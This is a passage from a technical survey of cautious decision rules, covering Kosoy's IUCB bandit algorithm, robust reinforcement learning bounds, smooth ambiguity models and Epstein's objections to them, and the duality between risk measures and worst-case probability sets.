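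An adversary gains little by giving good rewards at first. If the arm yields a total of 600 over the first 1,000 pulls and nothing after that, the agent abandons it about 120 pulls later. By then, the agent has averaged about 0.54 per pull, still more than the 0.5 guaranteed under the unfavourable hypothesis. For any pattern of rewards, the agent's total shortfall from 0.5 per pull stays below about 13. The CVaR learner described earlier had no such protection when its arm's chance of reward dropped after 10,000 good rounds. The difference comes from the benchmark as well as the algorithm, because under maximin regret the good rounds offset the bad ones and the agent is not penalised for failing to foresee the drop.

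So the agent is pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open and optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Optimism leads it to useful evidence, because it can learn which hypotheses to reject. It stays pessimistic about what a hypothesis leaves open because no amount of evidence would let it predict what an adversary inside a true hypothesis will do next.

The prior over hypotheses can also be imprecise, as Kosoy remarked in a forum discussion, which gives the agent a set of priors. If the set contains every prior, an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward would again never leave the safe arm. Using regret instead of reward gives the usual worst-case regret, which compares the agent's performance under each hypothesis with the best achievable under that hypothesis. Always pulling the safe arm has a regret of 0.1 per round under the favourable hypothesis, so this criterion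 rules it out. The regret bounds below are worst-case bounds that hold for every hypothesis in the class and need no prior.

### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise upper confidence bound or IUCB, applies this combination of optimism and pessimism to classes with infinitely many hypotheses and arms. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
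2. It finds the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and that hypothesis's maximin arm.
3. It pulls this arm repeatedly and averages the outcomes, until the average is informative enough to shrink the confidence set substantially.
4. It removes the hypotheses that fit the average too poorly, then returns to step 2.

The outcomes here are vectors that can contain more than the reward, which alone is often too little feedback to learn from. The agent measures how far each remaining hypothesis is from those that fit the average outcome exactly. It ends the cycle when √τ × w reaches 2(D + 1)η, where w is the largest such distance, τ is the number of pulls in the cycle, D is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and η sets the width of the error margin. The agent then keeps the hypotheses within η/√τ of those that fit exactly. This narrows the confidence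 set in one direction by a factor of at least 2(D + 1).

If the average outcome in a cycle is close to what the optimistic hypothesis allows, the agent earns at least about that hypothesis's maximin value. As long as the true hypothesis is still in the confidence set, its maximin value is no higher, so the agent has almost no regret, even if the optimistic hypothesis is false. If the average is not close, the agent may have regret, but it can use the evidence to shrink the confidence set. The set can shrink this much only about D² times, up to a logarithmic factor, before it is too thin for the remaining errors to matter.

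The true hypothesis survives with high probability even though outcomes may come from a different distribution on every round. Each distribution's mean satisfies the constraints that the true hypothesis imposes, so random deviations from those constraints tend to cancel out. Azuma's inequality, which bounds sums of such deviations without assuming independent draws, replaces the inequalities used for ordinary bandits.

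In Kosoy's traffic example, described earlier, the roads to the beach and the cinema each have one intersection, where they meet a road that other drivers use. The reward is minus the total time spent at red lights. A hypothesis consists of two numbers: the expected total of beach and cinema trips, and the expected number of trips on the crossing road. In the first cycle, the most optimistic hypothesis is that there is no traffic. The agent counts the trips, rejects that hypothesis and moves to others with realistic totals.

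The hypotheses don't specify how the residents split between the beach and the cinema. For any setting of the lights, the worst case is that they all take the road with the longer average wait. A maximin agent can therefore do no better than to give the two roads equal waits. A Bayesian agent that expected a sunny week might favour the beach road, which would reduce waiting if the agent was right and increase it if everyone went to the cinema.

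### What the regret bound depends on

For this algorithm, Kosoy proves that the expected maximin regret is at most of order

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N + D² × C,

ignoring logarithms. W is the number of independent linear constraints that a hypothesis places on the expected outcome of an arm, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The number of arms does not appear, because the agent only ever pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis. The reward may also jump abruptly from one arm to the next. If a small change in the lights made every driver switch roads, the bound would still hold.

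The parameter S is the sine of an angle. The constraints of a hypothesis define a flat surface, and the admissible expected outcomes are the points where this surface meets the region of possible outcomes. If the surface barely enters the region, an average outcome can almost satisfy the constraints but be far from every admissible outcome. The agent then needs very precise data to tell whether the hypothesis is failing. When the region is a disc of radius 1 and the surface is a line at distance 0.6 from the centre, 1/S is at most 1.25. At a distance of 0.99 it can be about 7, and it grows without limit as the line approaches a tangent.

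R resembles the condition number of a matrix. It is large when some differences between hypotheses affect the constraints much less than others do, so that the agent needs more data to detect them. For ordinary linear bandits, where each hypothesis gives every arm one expected reward, S is 1 and R is at most 2. The bound is then of order D²√N, whereas the best algorithms for that special case achieve D√N. Kosoy's 2024 thesis shows that, for some problems, no bound that is a power of the other quantities can leave out R or S.

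The regret bound grows as √N, as it does for ordinary bandits, but its coefficient can be large. Kosoy describes a doctor who adjusts a patient's medication each month. Formulas that are known except for a few constants predict two of the three symptoms, and the hypotheses make no prediction about the third. Here R is at most 12, S is 1, D is 10 and W is 5, so the coefficient of √N is about 4,600. If rewards span a range of 2, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 5 million months, even ignoring constants and logarithms. An actual doctor might learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

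### A general theory of robust learning

Appel and Kosoy extend these results beyond linear bandits by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced to measure how hard it is to learn to act well in a given class of environments. The agent has an estimate of how the environment responds to each action. It picks a probability distribution over actions so that, under every hypothesis, either the agent's regret is low or its observations are likely to distinguish that hypothesis from its estimate. The coefficient is the highest regret the agent can have under hypotheses within a statistical distance ε of the estimate, if it picks the best distribution.

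When hypotheses contain sets, this distance has to be one-way. If the agent estimates an arm's chance at 0.7, the hypothesis that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.8 is at distance 0, because that range includes 0.7. A range of 0.75 to 0.8 would put the hypothesis at a small positive distance. Appel and Kosoy also soften the cutoff at ε, because with a sharp cutoff they could not bound the regret under hypotheses just outside it.

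If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate well enough, its regret over T rounds grows like T raised to a power below 1. No algorithm achieves this when the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. These results determine which classes are learnable in this sense, but they are less precise about how fast an agent can learn them. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2).

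The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the bettor bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the total squared error relative to a true hypothesis is therefore at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

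A prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The agent may then pick the arm because it expects more reward than the arm gives. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. A Bayesian learner with complete hypotheses does not need this bettor, since an accurate estimate of the whole distribution also gives the right expected reward.

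For linear bandits, the new method improves the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from D² to D. If the doctor in the earlier example chooses from a finite list of doses and rewards are between 0 and 1, the bound becomes informative after about 290,000 months, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. Most earlier work on such processes builds the sets as balls around a known model and trains the agent on the model at the centre, for instance a simulator. Here, the agent has to learn the sets while acting in the real environment. It chooses a complete policy before each episode, so one episode counts as one round. With S, A and H again the numbers of states, actions and steps, and T the number of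 episodes, the regret is at most of order

H √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms, if the hypotheses allow nature to keep the expected total reward of an episode at or below 1.

One step in Appel and Kosoy's proof shows that an agent can achieve low regret without predicting the results of every action. The class of all such processes is too large to estimate directly, so they replace each hypothesis with a vaguer one. The vaguer hypothesis includes, for each step and state, one recommended action and a guaranteed minimum for the reward plus the value of the next state if the agent takes that action. It includes no predictions about the other actions. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the vaguer one, and low regret under the vaguer one implies low regret under the original.

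The earlier bound of Tian and colleagues was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), where one factor of H comes from a different scaling of rewards. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, and with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the new bound is smaller only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Neither IUCB nor the algorithm for robust Markov decision processes is guaranteed to run in reasonable time. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm is known for zero-sum games, but it requires the agent to observe its opponent's actions, which is an unnatural assumption when the "opponent" stands for whatever the agent cannot predict. Since then, Kosoy and Pathak have studied the computational problem for bandits,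 and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has tested implemented agents.

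## Both kinds of caution in degrees: smooth ambiguity models

A maximin agent considers only the worst distribution in its set, however unlikely that distribution seems, and a Bayesian agent considers only the average. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed the smooth ambiguity model, which allows any degree of caution in between. The model also lets an agent be risk averse and ambiguity averse to different extents.

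### A curve for outcomes and a curve for hypotheses

The agent has several hypotheses, each with one distribution over outcomes, and a prior π over the hypotheses, known as a second-order prior. To value a reward X, it first calculates the expected utility of X under each hypothesis h. It then applies an increasing function φ to each of these numbers and averages the results:

V(X) = Σ_h π(h) φ(E_h[u(X)]).

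A concave u makes the agent averse to spread in rewards, as in ordinary expected utility theory. A concave φ makes it averse to spread in expected utility across hypotheses. Applying the inverse of φ to V gives a value in units of utility.

Suppose the chance of winning a bet on an urn is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal weight on each, and a win is worth 1. If φ is the square root, the agent averages 0.5 and 0.866 to get 0.683, then squares this to value the bet at 0.467. The agent therefore prefers a known even chance, which is worth 0.5, although the overall chance of winning is the same.

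The same φ produces Ellsberg's choices. If the agent gives equal weight to the urn of 90 balls holding 15 or 45 black balls, a $100 bet on red is worth 33.3 to it and a bet on black 31.1. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 66.7 and one on "red or yellow" 65.6. A maximin agent with the same two hypotheses makes the same choices but values the ambiguous bets much lower, at 16.7 and 50. Neither agent makes Allais's choices if it accepts the stated odds, because each bet then has only one expected utility for φ to transform.

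Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ from two attitudes to risk. The agent's choices among lotteries with known odds follow expected utility theory and reveal u. Its choices among bets on which hypothesis is true also follow expected utility theory, but possibly with a different utility function v, and these choices reveal the second-order prior. The agent treats any other bet as a bet on the hypotheses that pays, under each hypothesis, the sure amount the agent would find as good as the original bet if it knew that hypothesis was true. So φ is concave exactly when v is more concave than u. For example, a manager might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain expert is the best informed, and be more cautious about this guess than about a 20 per cent chance in a lottery.

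This answers Hill's complaint that an interval of probabilities can reflect either little information or little tolerance for uncertainty. To find how a contract would change if the worker became more ambiguity averse, an economist can make φ more concave and leave π unchanged. Under the maximin rule, the economist would have to enlarge the worker's set of distributions, which could equally represent a worker who knows less.

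### From the Bayesian agent to the maximin agent

If φ is linear, V is the expected utility under the average of the hypotheses, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. As φ becomes more and more concave, the agent's ranking approaches that of the maximin rule applied to every hypothesis with positive weight. The exponential function φ(x) = −exp(−x/ξ) covers the whole range with one parameter, where a smaller ξ means more caution. Linear and exponential functions are the only ones for which adding the same amount to all expected utilities never changes the agent's choices.

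The table gives the value of the urn whose chance of winning is 0.25 or 0.75.

| φ | Equal weights | Weight of 1 per cent on 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.500 | 0.745 |
| Exponential, ξ = 1 | 0.469 | 0.744 |
| Exponential, ξ = 0.1 | 0.319 | 0.659 |
| Exponential, ξ = 0.01 | 0.257 | 0.296 |
| Maximin | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A moderately cautious smooth agent gives little weight to an unlikely bad hypothesis, whereas a maximin agent ignores how likely a hypothesis is once it is in the set. The smooth agent's choices therefore depend less on which hypotheses its designer includes, but the designer has to supply a second-order prior. Gilboa and Marinacci's question about where a prior comes from applies to this prior too.

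The smooth model also reduces the problem of unwelcome news but doesn't remove it. Suppose the urn again has 15 or 45 black balls, and the agent wins $100 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise it hears that the ball is not yellow, then bets on red or black. With the square root as φ, the agent plans to bet on black. After the news, it updates its second-order prior by Bayes' rule and values a bet on red at 49.2 and one on black at 49.1, so it switches to red. It would pay about $1.06 not to hear the news. A maximin agent with the same two hypotheses would pay $16.67.

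### Epstein's construction urn

In *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) used two thought experiments to question the model's foundations, including its separation of ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it.

One of them adds a second urn to Ellsberg's problem. A "construction urn" holds three balls labelled r, b or g, and the bettor knows only that exactly one is labelled r. A draw from it determines the contents of a three-ball Ellsberg urn, which always has one red ball. The other two balls are one blue and one green if the draw is r, two blue if it is b, and two green if it is g. Epstein argues that someone who makes Ellsberg's choices about the colours should make similar choices about the labels, preferring a bet on r to one on b, and a bet on "b or g" to one on "r or g".

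Both choices together seem inconsistent with the smooth model. If the hypotheses are the three possible contents of the Ellsberg urn, a bet on a label is a bet on which hypothesis is true. The agent follows expected utility theory for such bets, so no second-order prior can produce both choices.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein has chosen the wrong hypotheses. The bettor knows how many balls are labelled r, but this rules out none of the three possible draws, so Epstein's version cannot represent that knowledge. They instead treat the draws from both urns as outcomes and the possible contents of the construction urn as hypotheses. With six balls, two of them labelled r, there are five hypotheses, since the number labelled b can be anything from 0 to 4. The table uses equal weights and the square root as φ.

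| Bet | Chance of winning under the five hypotheses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red, or label r | 1/3 under all five | 0.333 |
| Blue | 5/9, 4/9, 1/3, 2/9, 1/9 | 0.312 |
| Label b | 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 0.252 |

The agent now avoids the ambiguous bet for both urns, and more strongly for the labels, which it knows less about. If it learns that there is at least one b and one g, it rules out the two extreme hypotheses, and the value of the bet on blue rises to 0.327. Epstein had argued that φ would have to change to produce this rise, which would mean economists could not measure someone's φ with urns and then apply it to financial markets. In the reply's version, only the second-order prior changes.

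This is a convincing answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the bet's value still depends on the choice of hypotheses. With Epstein's three hypotheses and equal weights, the chance of blue is 1/3, 2/3 or 0, and the bet's value under the same square-root function is 0.216 instead of 0.312. An experimenter who inferred φ from a person's price for the bet would therefore get a different φ under each description. To choose between descriptions, Klibanoff and colleagues require the outcomes to be detailed enough to represent everything the agent has been told. This rule works well for urns, where the experimenter supplies the information, but is harder to apply when the agent's evidence is vague.

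Epstein suggested that the agent would treat a two-stage lottery with known odds as if it were ambiguous. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that an agent that knows the contents of the construction urn has only one hypothesis left, so it multiplies the probabilities of the two stages. Their reply also implies that an ambiguity-averse person should price Halevy's four urns as the maximin rule predicts, which almost none of the subjects did. The subjects whom Wu and colleagues taught to reduce compound lotteries fit the model better, since they still avoided unknown urns.

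Epstein also objects that the assumption about bets on the construction urn cannot be tested, because nobody can settle such a bet if the urn exists only in the agent's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the model still makes testable predictions about ordinary bets. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) later derived the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts alone, which removes much of the objection. They focus especially on agents who believe that data could eventually reveal the true distribution.

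### Splitting a bet between two urns

In Epstein's other experiment, each of two urns holds 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportions that are independent across the urns. Epstein finds it natural for an ambiguity-averse person to be indifferent between betting everything on red from one urn and betting half on red from each. The person should also prefer a sure half of the prize to betting half on blue from urn 1 and half on red from urn 2. No smooth agent with a concave φ has both of these preferences.

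Suppose each urn has 10 or 40 red balls with equal weight, and φ is again the square root.

| Bet | Smooth model | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Red from urn 1 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Half the stake on red from each urn | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Half the prize for certain | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Half on blue from urn 1, half on red from urn 2 | 0.475 | 0.200 |

Klibanoff and colleagues accept the preference for the sure half but argue that splitting the stake should be strictly better than betting on one urn. Two independent urns are unlikely to both be unfavourable, so splitting reduces exposure to each. A maximin agent gets no benefit from splitting because it assumes the worst about both urns at once. They compare this agent to an infinitely risk-averse investor who sees no point in diversifying. If the urns were known to have identical contents, splitting would offer no protection, and the smooth agent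 would be indifferent too.

An experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji found a link between ambiguity aversion and a preference for splitting. This supports the smooth model as a description of people, but it does not settle which model suits an agent whose designer has no reason to think that the unknowns are independent. Such a designer may want a maximin agent because it does not count on diversification.

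### Distrusting the hypotheses and their weights

The smooth agent is unsure which of its hypotheses is true, but it doesn't consider that all of them may be slightly wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent added this second doubt in 2007, in work on decisions that depend on a hidden state. One parameter controls how much their agent worries about errors in the hypotheses, and another controls how much it worries about errors in the weights on them.

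Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, put this into a general theory. The agent first values X under hypothesis h by

v_h = min over p of { E_p[u(X)] + λ KL(p‖h) }.

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. An imagined adversary may replace h with any distribution p, but pays a penalty that grows as p moves away from h. A low λ makes such changes cheap, so it represents strong distrust of each hypothesis. The value v_h is the entropic risk of the utility u(X) under h, with λ in place of θ. The agent then combines these values with the exponential φ:

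V = −ξ log Σ_h π(h) exp(−v_h/ξ).

A low ξ means that the agent strongly distrusts the weights. As λ grows without limit, the agent comes to trust each hypothesis, and the formula becomes the smooth model. If ξ also shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the maximin rule, and if ξ instead grows without limit, it becomes the Bayesian rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give axioms for a broad family of rules that includes this one, but leave a full axiomatic analysis of the Bayesian versions to later work.

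An agent that believes all its hypotheses are false cannot treat π(h) as the probability that h is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as the probability that h is the hypothesis closest to the truth. The weights then have a meaning even when the prior leaves out the truth, which is a problem for an ordinary Bayesian. But the penalty protects the agent mainly against distributions close to a hypothesis it already has. It does not help the agent discover a pattern unlike any of its hypotheses, such as the coin with ever longer runs.

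### When the two penalties merge

Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, asks when an agent with two penalties is really an agent with one. Substituting the entropic formula for v_h gives

V = −ξ log Σ_h π(h) (E_h[exp(−u(X)/λ)])^(λ/ξ).

If λ = ξ, the exponent is 1, so the sum is an expectation under the average of the hypotheses. V is then the entropic risk of u(X) under the Bayesian predictive distribution. This holds for every set of hypotheses and every prior, and requires no data.

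Hashidate explains the result with the chain rule for relative entropy. Suppose the adversary distorts the joint distribution of hypotheses and outcomes, changing the weights from π to ν and each hypothesis h to p_h. The relative entropy of the whole distortion is

KL(ν‖π) + Σ_h ν(h) KL(p_h‖h).

The two-penalty agent multiplies the first term by ξ and the second by λ. If ξ and λ are equal, the combined penalty is their common value times the relative entropy of the whole distortion. Hashidate also proves that if ξ and λ differ, and the prior gives weight to more than one hypothesis, the combined penalty is not a multiple of any single relative entropy. The exponential φ is also the only increasing continuous function that makes the layers merge in this way.

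An agent with equal penalties responds only to the predictive distribution, so it cannot show the ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's choices, even though its designer gave it a separate penalty for doubts about the weights. The table compares the urn whose chance of winning is 0.25 or 0.75 with a bet that has an even chance under every hypothesis. Here λ is 1 and utility equals reward.

| ξ | Chance of 0.25 or 0.75 | Chance of 0.5 under every hypothesis |
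|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.380 |

The agent avoids the ambiguous urn only if ξ is below λ, and it prefers that urn when ξ is above λ. It values the even chance at less than 0.5 because it distrusts those odds too. If it were certain of the even odds, it would value the bet at 0.5 in every row.

When the penalties differ, the agent's apparent caution depends on the bet. Hashidate defines a bet's exposure R as the share of its predictive variance that comes from disagreement among the hypotheses about its mean. For small stakes, the agent behaves like a single-penalty agent with parameter θ′, where

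1/θ′ = (1 − R)/λ + R/ξ.

In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two economic forecasts. One puts the chances of a boom, a normal year and a crash at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the other at 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Both give a normal year the same chance, so a claim that pays in a normal year has an exposure of 0. A claim that pays in a boom has an exposure of about 0.099. With λ = 1 and ξ = 3, the formula gives a θ′ of 1 for the normal-year claim and 1.071 for the boom claim. No single parameter fits both claims, and Hashidate proves that this is true whenever there are two distinct hypotheses and at least three states. With only two states, every bet has the same exposure, and the proof covers a particular example.

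An observer can use this variation to identify both penalties, finding λ from the normal-year claim and then ξ from the boom claim. However, the observer has to know which hypotheses the investor is considering, and the stakes must be small. If the boom claim pays one full unit of utility, the exact θ′ is 1.062, and the formula then gives an estimate for ξ of about 2.4 instead of 3. The method also fails under a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for unknown probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, because every bet then has the same exposure and small bets reveal only the blend of the two parameters.

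### Versions for learning agents

Reinforcement learning researchers have built both separate and merged forms of caution, often without using the economists' terms. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a belief over Markov decision processes and apply an exponential utility function to the expected return in each. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

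−ξ log Σ_h π(h) exp(−E_h[return]/ξ),

which is the smooth model with a linear u. The agent is averse to uncertainty about the environment and indifferent to randomness within it. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggest this for problems such as autonomous driving, where they think most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. They also consider a version that applies CVaR across the models, as Wang and Zhou do.

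They contrast this with applying the utility function to the return itself, which they describe as sensitive only to randomness within each environment. That description is too narrow, because the Bayesian agent from the earlier example, which had to commit to an arm for 100 pulls, applied its utility function to the total reward and still avoided the arm with the unknown chance.

Their experiments give little evidence about whether this kind of caution helps. In a grid world, the cautious and neutral agents performed almost identically. In an option-pricing problem, the agent with ξ = 1,000 was overly cautious, while those with ξ = 100 and ξ = 10 behaved much like an ordinary learner. Since a larger ξ should mean less caution, this ordering may reflect training noise more than the objective.

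Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, merge the two kinds of caution. They treat learning as one planning problem whose state includes the history so far, and therefore the agent's current belief about the environment. The agent maximises the CVaR of the total return. Their example is an automated taxi whose direct route is fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic and unlucky traffic lights coincide. The taxi does not know the day's traffic at the start, and the lights remain random even after it learns the traffic, but a late passenger has no reason to care which of the two caused the delay.

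Rigter and colleagues prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary that can multiply both the prior probability of a bad environment and the probabilities of bad transitions within it. The product of these factors along any history can be at most 1/α. At α = 0.25, the adversary could double the probability of a bad environment and double the probability of a bad sequence of events within it, or apply the whole factor of four to either one. This resembles Hashidate's case of equal penalties, since both apply a single limit or penalty to distortions of the joint distribution.

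The two objectives treat the urn with a chance of 0.25 or 0.75 differently. For a single draw, the average over the worse half of the models is 0.25 for this urn and 0.5 for a known even chance. The CVaR of the reward at level 0.5 is 0 in both cases, so Rigter and colleagues' agent would be indifferent. If the agent bets on 100 draws with replacement, the CVaR of its total is about 25 for the unknown urn and 46 for the known one. The merged objective therefore penalises ignorance when the same unknown chance affects many rewards, but a designer cannot adjust that penalty separately.

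In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) train an agent on a fixed dataset, without exploration, and apply a risk measure at each step. They train several models on the data and sample outcomes from all of them. The models' predictions differ for actions that the data do not cover, so the sampled outcomes spread out and the agent avoids those actions without a separate rule. In the Gaussian case, the variance of the sampled next state is σ_A² + σ_E², where σ_A measures the randomness within each model and σ_E the differences between them. An action with σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4 therefore gets the same penalty as one with σ_A = 5 and σ_E = 0. This is convenient if the designer wants to avoid both sources of variance, but it is the wrong objective for an agent that should accept familiar gambles and avoid unfamiliar actions.

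Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, apply the smooth model to supervised learning. They represent uncertainty about the distribution that generated the data with a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over probability distributions. After n observations, the centre of the posterior is a mixture with weight n/(n + a) on the observed data and a/(n + a) on a prior guess, where a is the strength of the prior. Averaging the expected loss over this posterior gives a form of ordinary regularised training, which they interpret as neutral to ambiguity. Their method adds smooth ambiguity aversion, so that a predictor also has to perform consistently across the plausible distributions. They report good accuracy and more stable performance in simulations and on real data.

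## Does duality make the two kinds of caution the same?

The agent with two penalties values a reward as if an adversary could change the probabilities but was penalized for doing so. The same description fits an ordinary risk measure, even when the agent has no doubts about its hypotheses. CVaR and entropic risk each equal a minimum over probability distributions, an equivalence called duality. If a CVaR agent chooses as though it assumed the worst distribution in a set, it is hard to see how it differs from a maximin agent.

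### CVaR as a worst case

Let P be the reference distribution. Suppose an adversary may replace P with any distribution Q that makes no event more than 1/α times as likely as it is under P. In other words, the density q of Q relative to P is never above 1/α. For any such Q and any threshold ξ,

E_Q[X] = ξ − E_P[q(ξ − X)] ≥ ξ − E_P[max(ξ − X, 0)]/α.

The inequality holds because the right-hand side ignores the cases where X is above ξ, which could only help, and gives every shortfall the largest density allowed. CVaR is the highest value of the right-hand side over all ξ, so E_Q[X] is never below CVaR. The adversary can bring it down to exactly CVaR by giving a density of 1/α to the worst α share of cases and 0 to the rest. Therefore

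CVaR_α(X) = min { E_Q[X] : Q has density at most 1/α relative to P }.

The earlier arm pays 1 with probability 0.9. With α at 0.5, the adversary can double the chance of a 0 from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives the CVaR of 0.8. In the first comparison of arms, the CVaR agent preferred a certain 0.85 to this gamble and the maximin agent did not. But a maximin agent whose credal set allows any chance of a 1 between 0.8 and 1 also takes the 0.85. The agents' disagreement about the other two arms disappears in the same way. The set for the even-chance arm becomes 0 to 1, and the set for the arm with a predictive chance of 0.6 becomes 0.2 to 1, so both agents prefer the arm with the predictive chance of 0.6.

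### Entropic risk as a penalised worst case

For entropic risk, the adversary's only limit is the relative-entropy penalty described earlier:

−θ log E_P[exp(−X/θ)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + θ KL(Q‖P) }.

To derive this, write Z for E_P[exp(−X/θ)], and let Q* be the distribution with density exp(−X/θ)/Z relative to P. It shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting the logarithm of this density into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every Q,

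E_Q[X] + θ KL(Q‖P) = −θ log Z + θ KL(Q‖Q*).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −θ log Z, at Q = Q*. Take the arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. When θ is 1, the adversary lowers that probability to about 0.768 and the penalty adds about 0.073, so the arm's value is 0.841. When θ is 0.1, the adversary makes a reward of 0 almost certain, and nearly all of the arm's value of 0.230 comes from the penalty.

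### The general theorem

Neither result is a coincidence. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, state a classical theorem about convex risk measures on a finite set of states. In terms of rewards, such a measure ρ has three properties. It never falls when the reward rises in every state, adding a sure amount to the reward adds the same amount to its value, and a mixture of two rewards is worth at least the same mixture of their values. A rule has these properties exactly when, for some penalty function D,

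ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + D(Q) }.

The penalty D(Q) may be infinite for some distributions Q. A risk measure ρ is coherent if, in addition, multiplying a reward by any positive factor multiplies its value by the same factor. One can choose D(Q) to be the highest value of ρ(X) − E_Q[X] over all rewards X. Doubling every X doubles this highest value but leaves the set of all rewards unchanged, so D(Q) equals twice itself and must be either zero or infinite. The distributions with zero penalty form a credal set, and ρ is the minimum expected reward over that set.

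Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof of the maximin theorem uses the same properties. The coherent risk measures are therefore exactly the maximin rules on rewards. This equivalence is a better reason to treat the two kinds of caution as the same than any similarity between particular formulas.

The theorem does not cover some cautious scores. The earlier agent that subtracted seven times the variance from the mean would rather have nothing than a free bet with no possible loss. Its score violates the first property, so no set of probability distributions can reproduce its choices.

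### Risk-sensitive and robust planning

Duality also applies to planning over many steps. In Zhang and colleagues' risk-sensitive Markov decision process, the value of action a in state s is

r(s, a) + γ ρ(value of the next state),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and ρ is a convex risk measure applied to the transition probabilities P for that state and action. In their soft robust process, the agent instead maximises expected reward while an adversary picks new transition probabilities at each step and pays a penalty for departing from P. If the penalty is the one that duality assigns to ρ, the two problems have the same values and the same optimal policies. A relative-entropy penalty gives entropic risk. A penalty that is zero within some distance of P and infinite beyond it gives the standard robust Markov decision process.

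Earlier equivalences for step-by-step risk covered only particular measures, such as CVaR, or needed a set of transition probabilities that changed with the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying the risk measure only to the next state, not to the agent's random choice of action. Introductory teaching now includes the connection. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists risk-averse processes among the models related to robust ones.

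A designer who is worried about a wrong model can therefore use an algorithm built for risk aversion. Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 in a simulator but only 0.7 in reality, so that failures are three times as common. The arm's CVaR at level 1/3, computed in the simulator, is 0.7, which equals its real expected reward. In general, this CVaR is a lower bound on an action's real expected reward whenever no outcome is more than three times as likely in reality as in the simulator.

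The equivalence covers only sets in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Suppose the first step of an episode pays 1 with probability p and the second pays 1 with probability 1 − p, where p is the same in both steps and lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The expected total is 1 for every p. An adversary that chooses separately uses 0.4 in the first step and 0.8 in the second, which lowers the expected total to 0.6 even though the agent knows that p is the same in both. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) shows that planning is NP-hard when the sets can link these choices arbitrarily, so researchers often let the adversary choose separately despite this loss.

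Separate choice also affects whether the agent can gain by randomising because, as Ou and Bi explain, it amounts to letting nature pick the probabilities after seeing the action. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that picks its side at random wins with probability 0.5 when nature has to commit first, but only 0.4 when nature sees which side the agent picked. Whether the environment can react to the action is a factual question if the set describes a real environment, but not if the agent is merely averse to spread.

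### Does the set describe the world?

In the forum discussion of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's (Diffractor's) introduction to infra-Bayesianism, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that risk aversion could justify worst-case reasoning, since people's risk aversion looks quite different. Kosoy replied that the two might not be so different, because duality turns infra-Bayesian beliefs into concave rules for valuing rewards. Appel made the stronger claim that all risk aversion can be interpreted as radical uncertainty about parts of the environment, plus an assumption that those parts will turn out as badly as possible.

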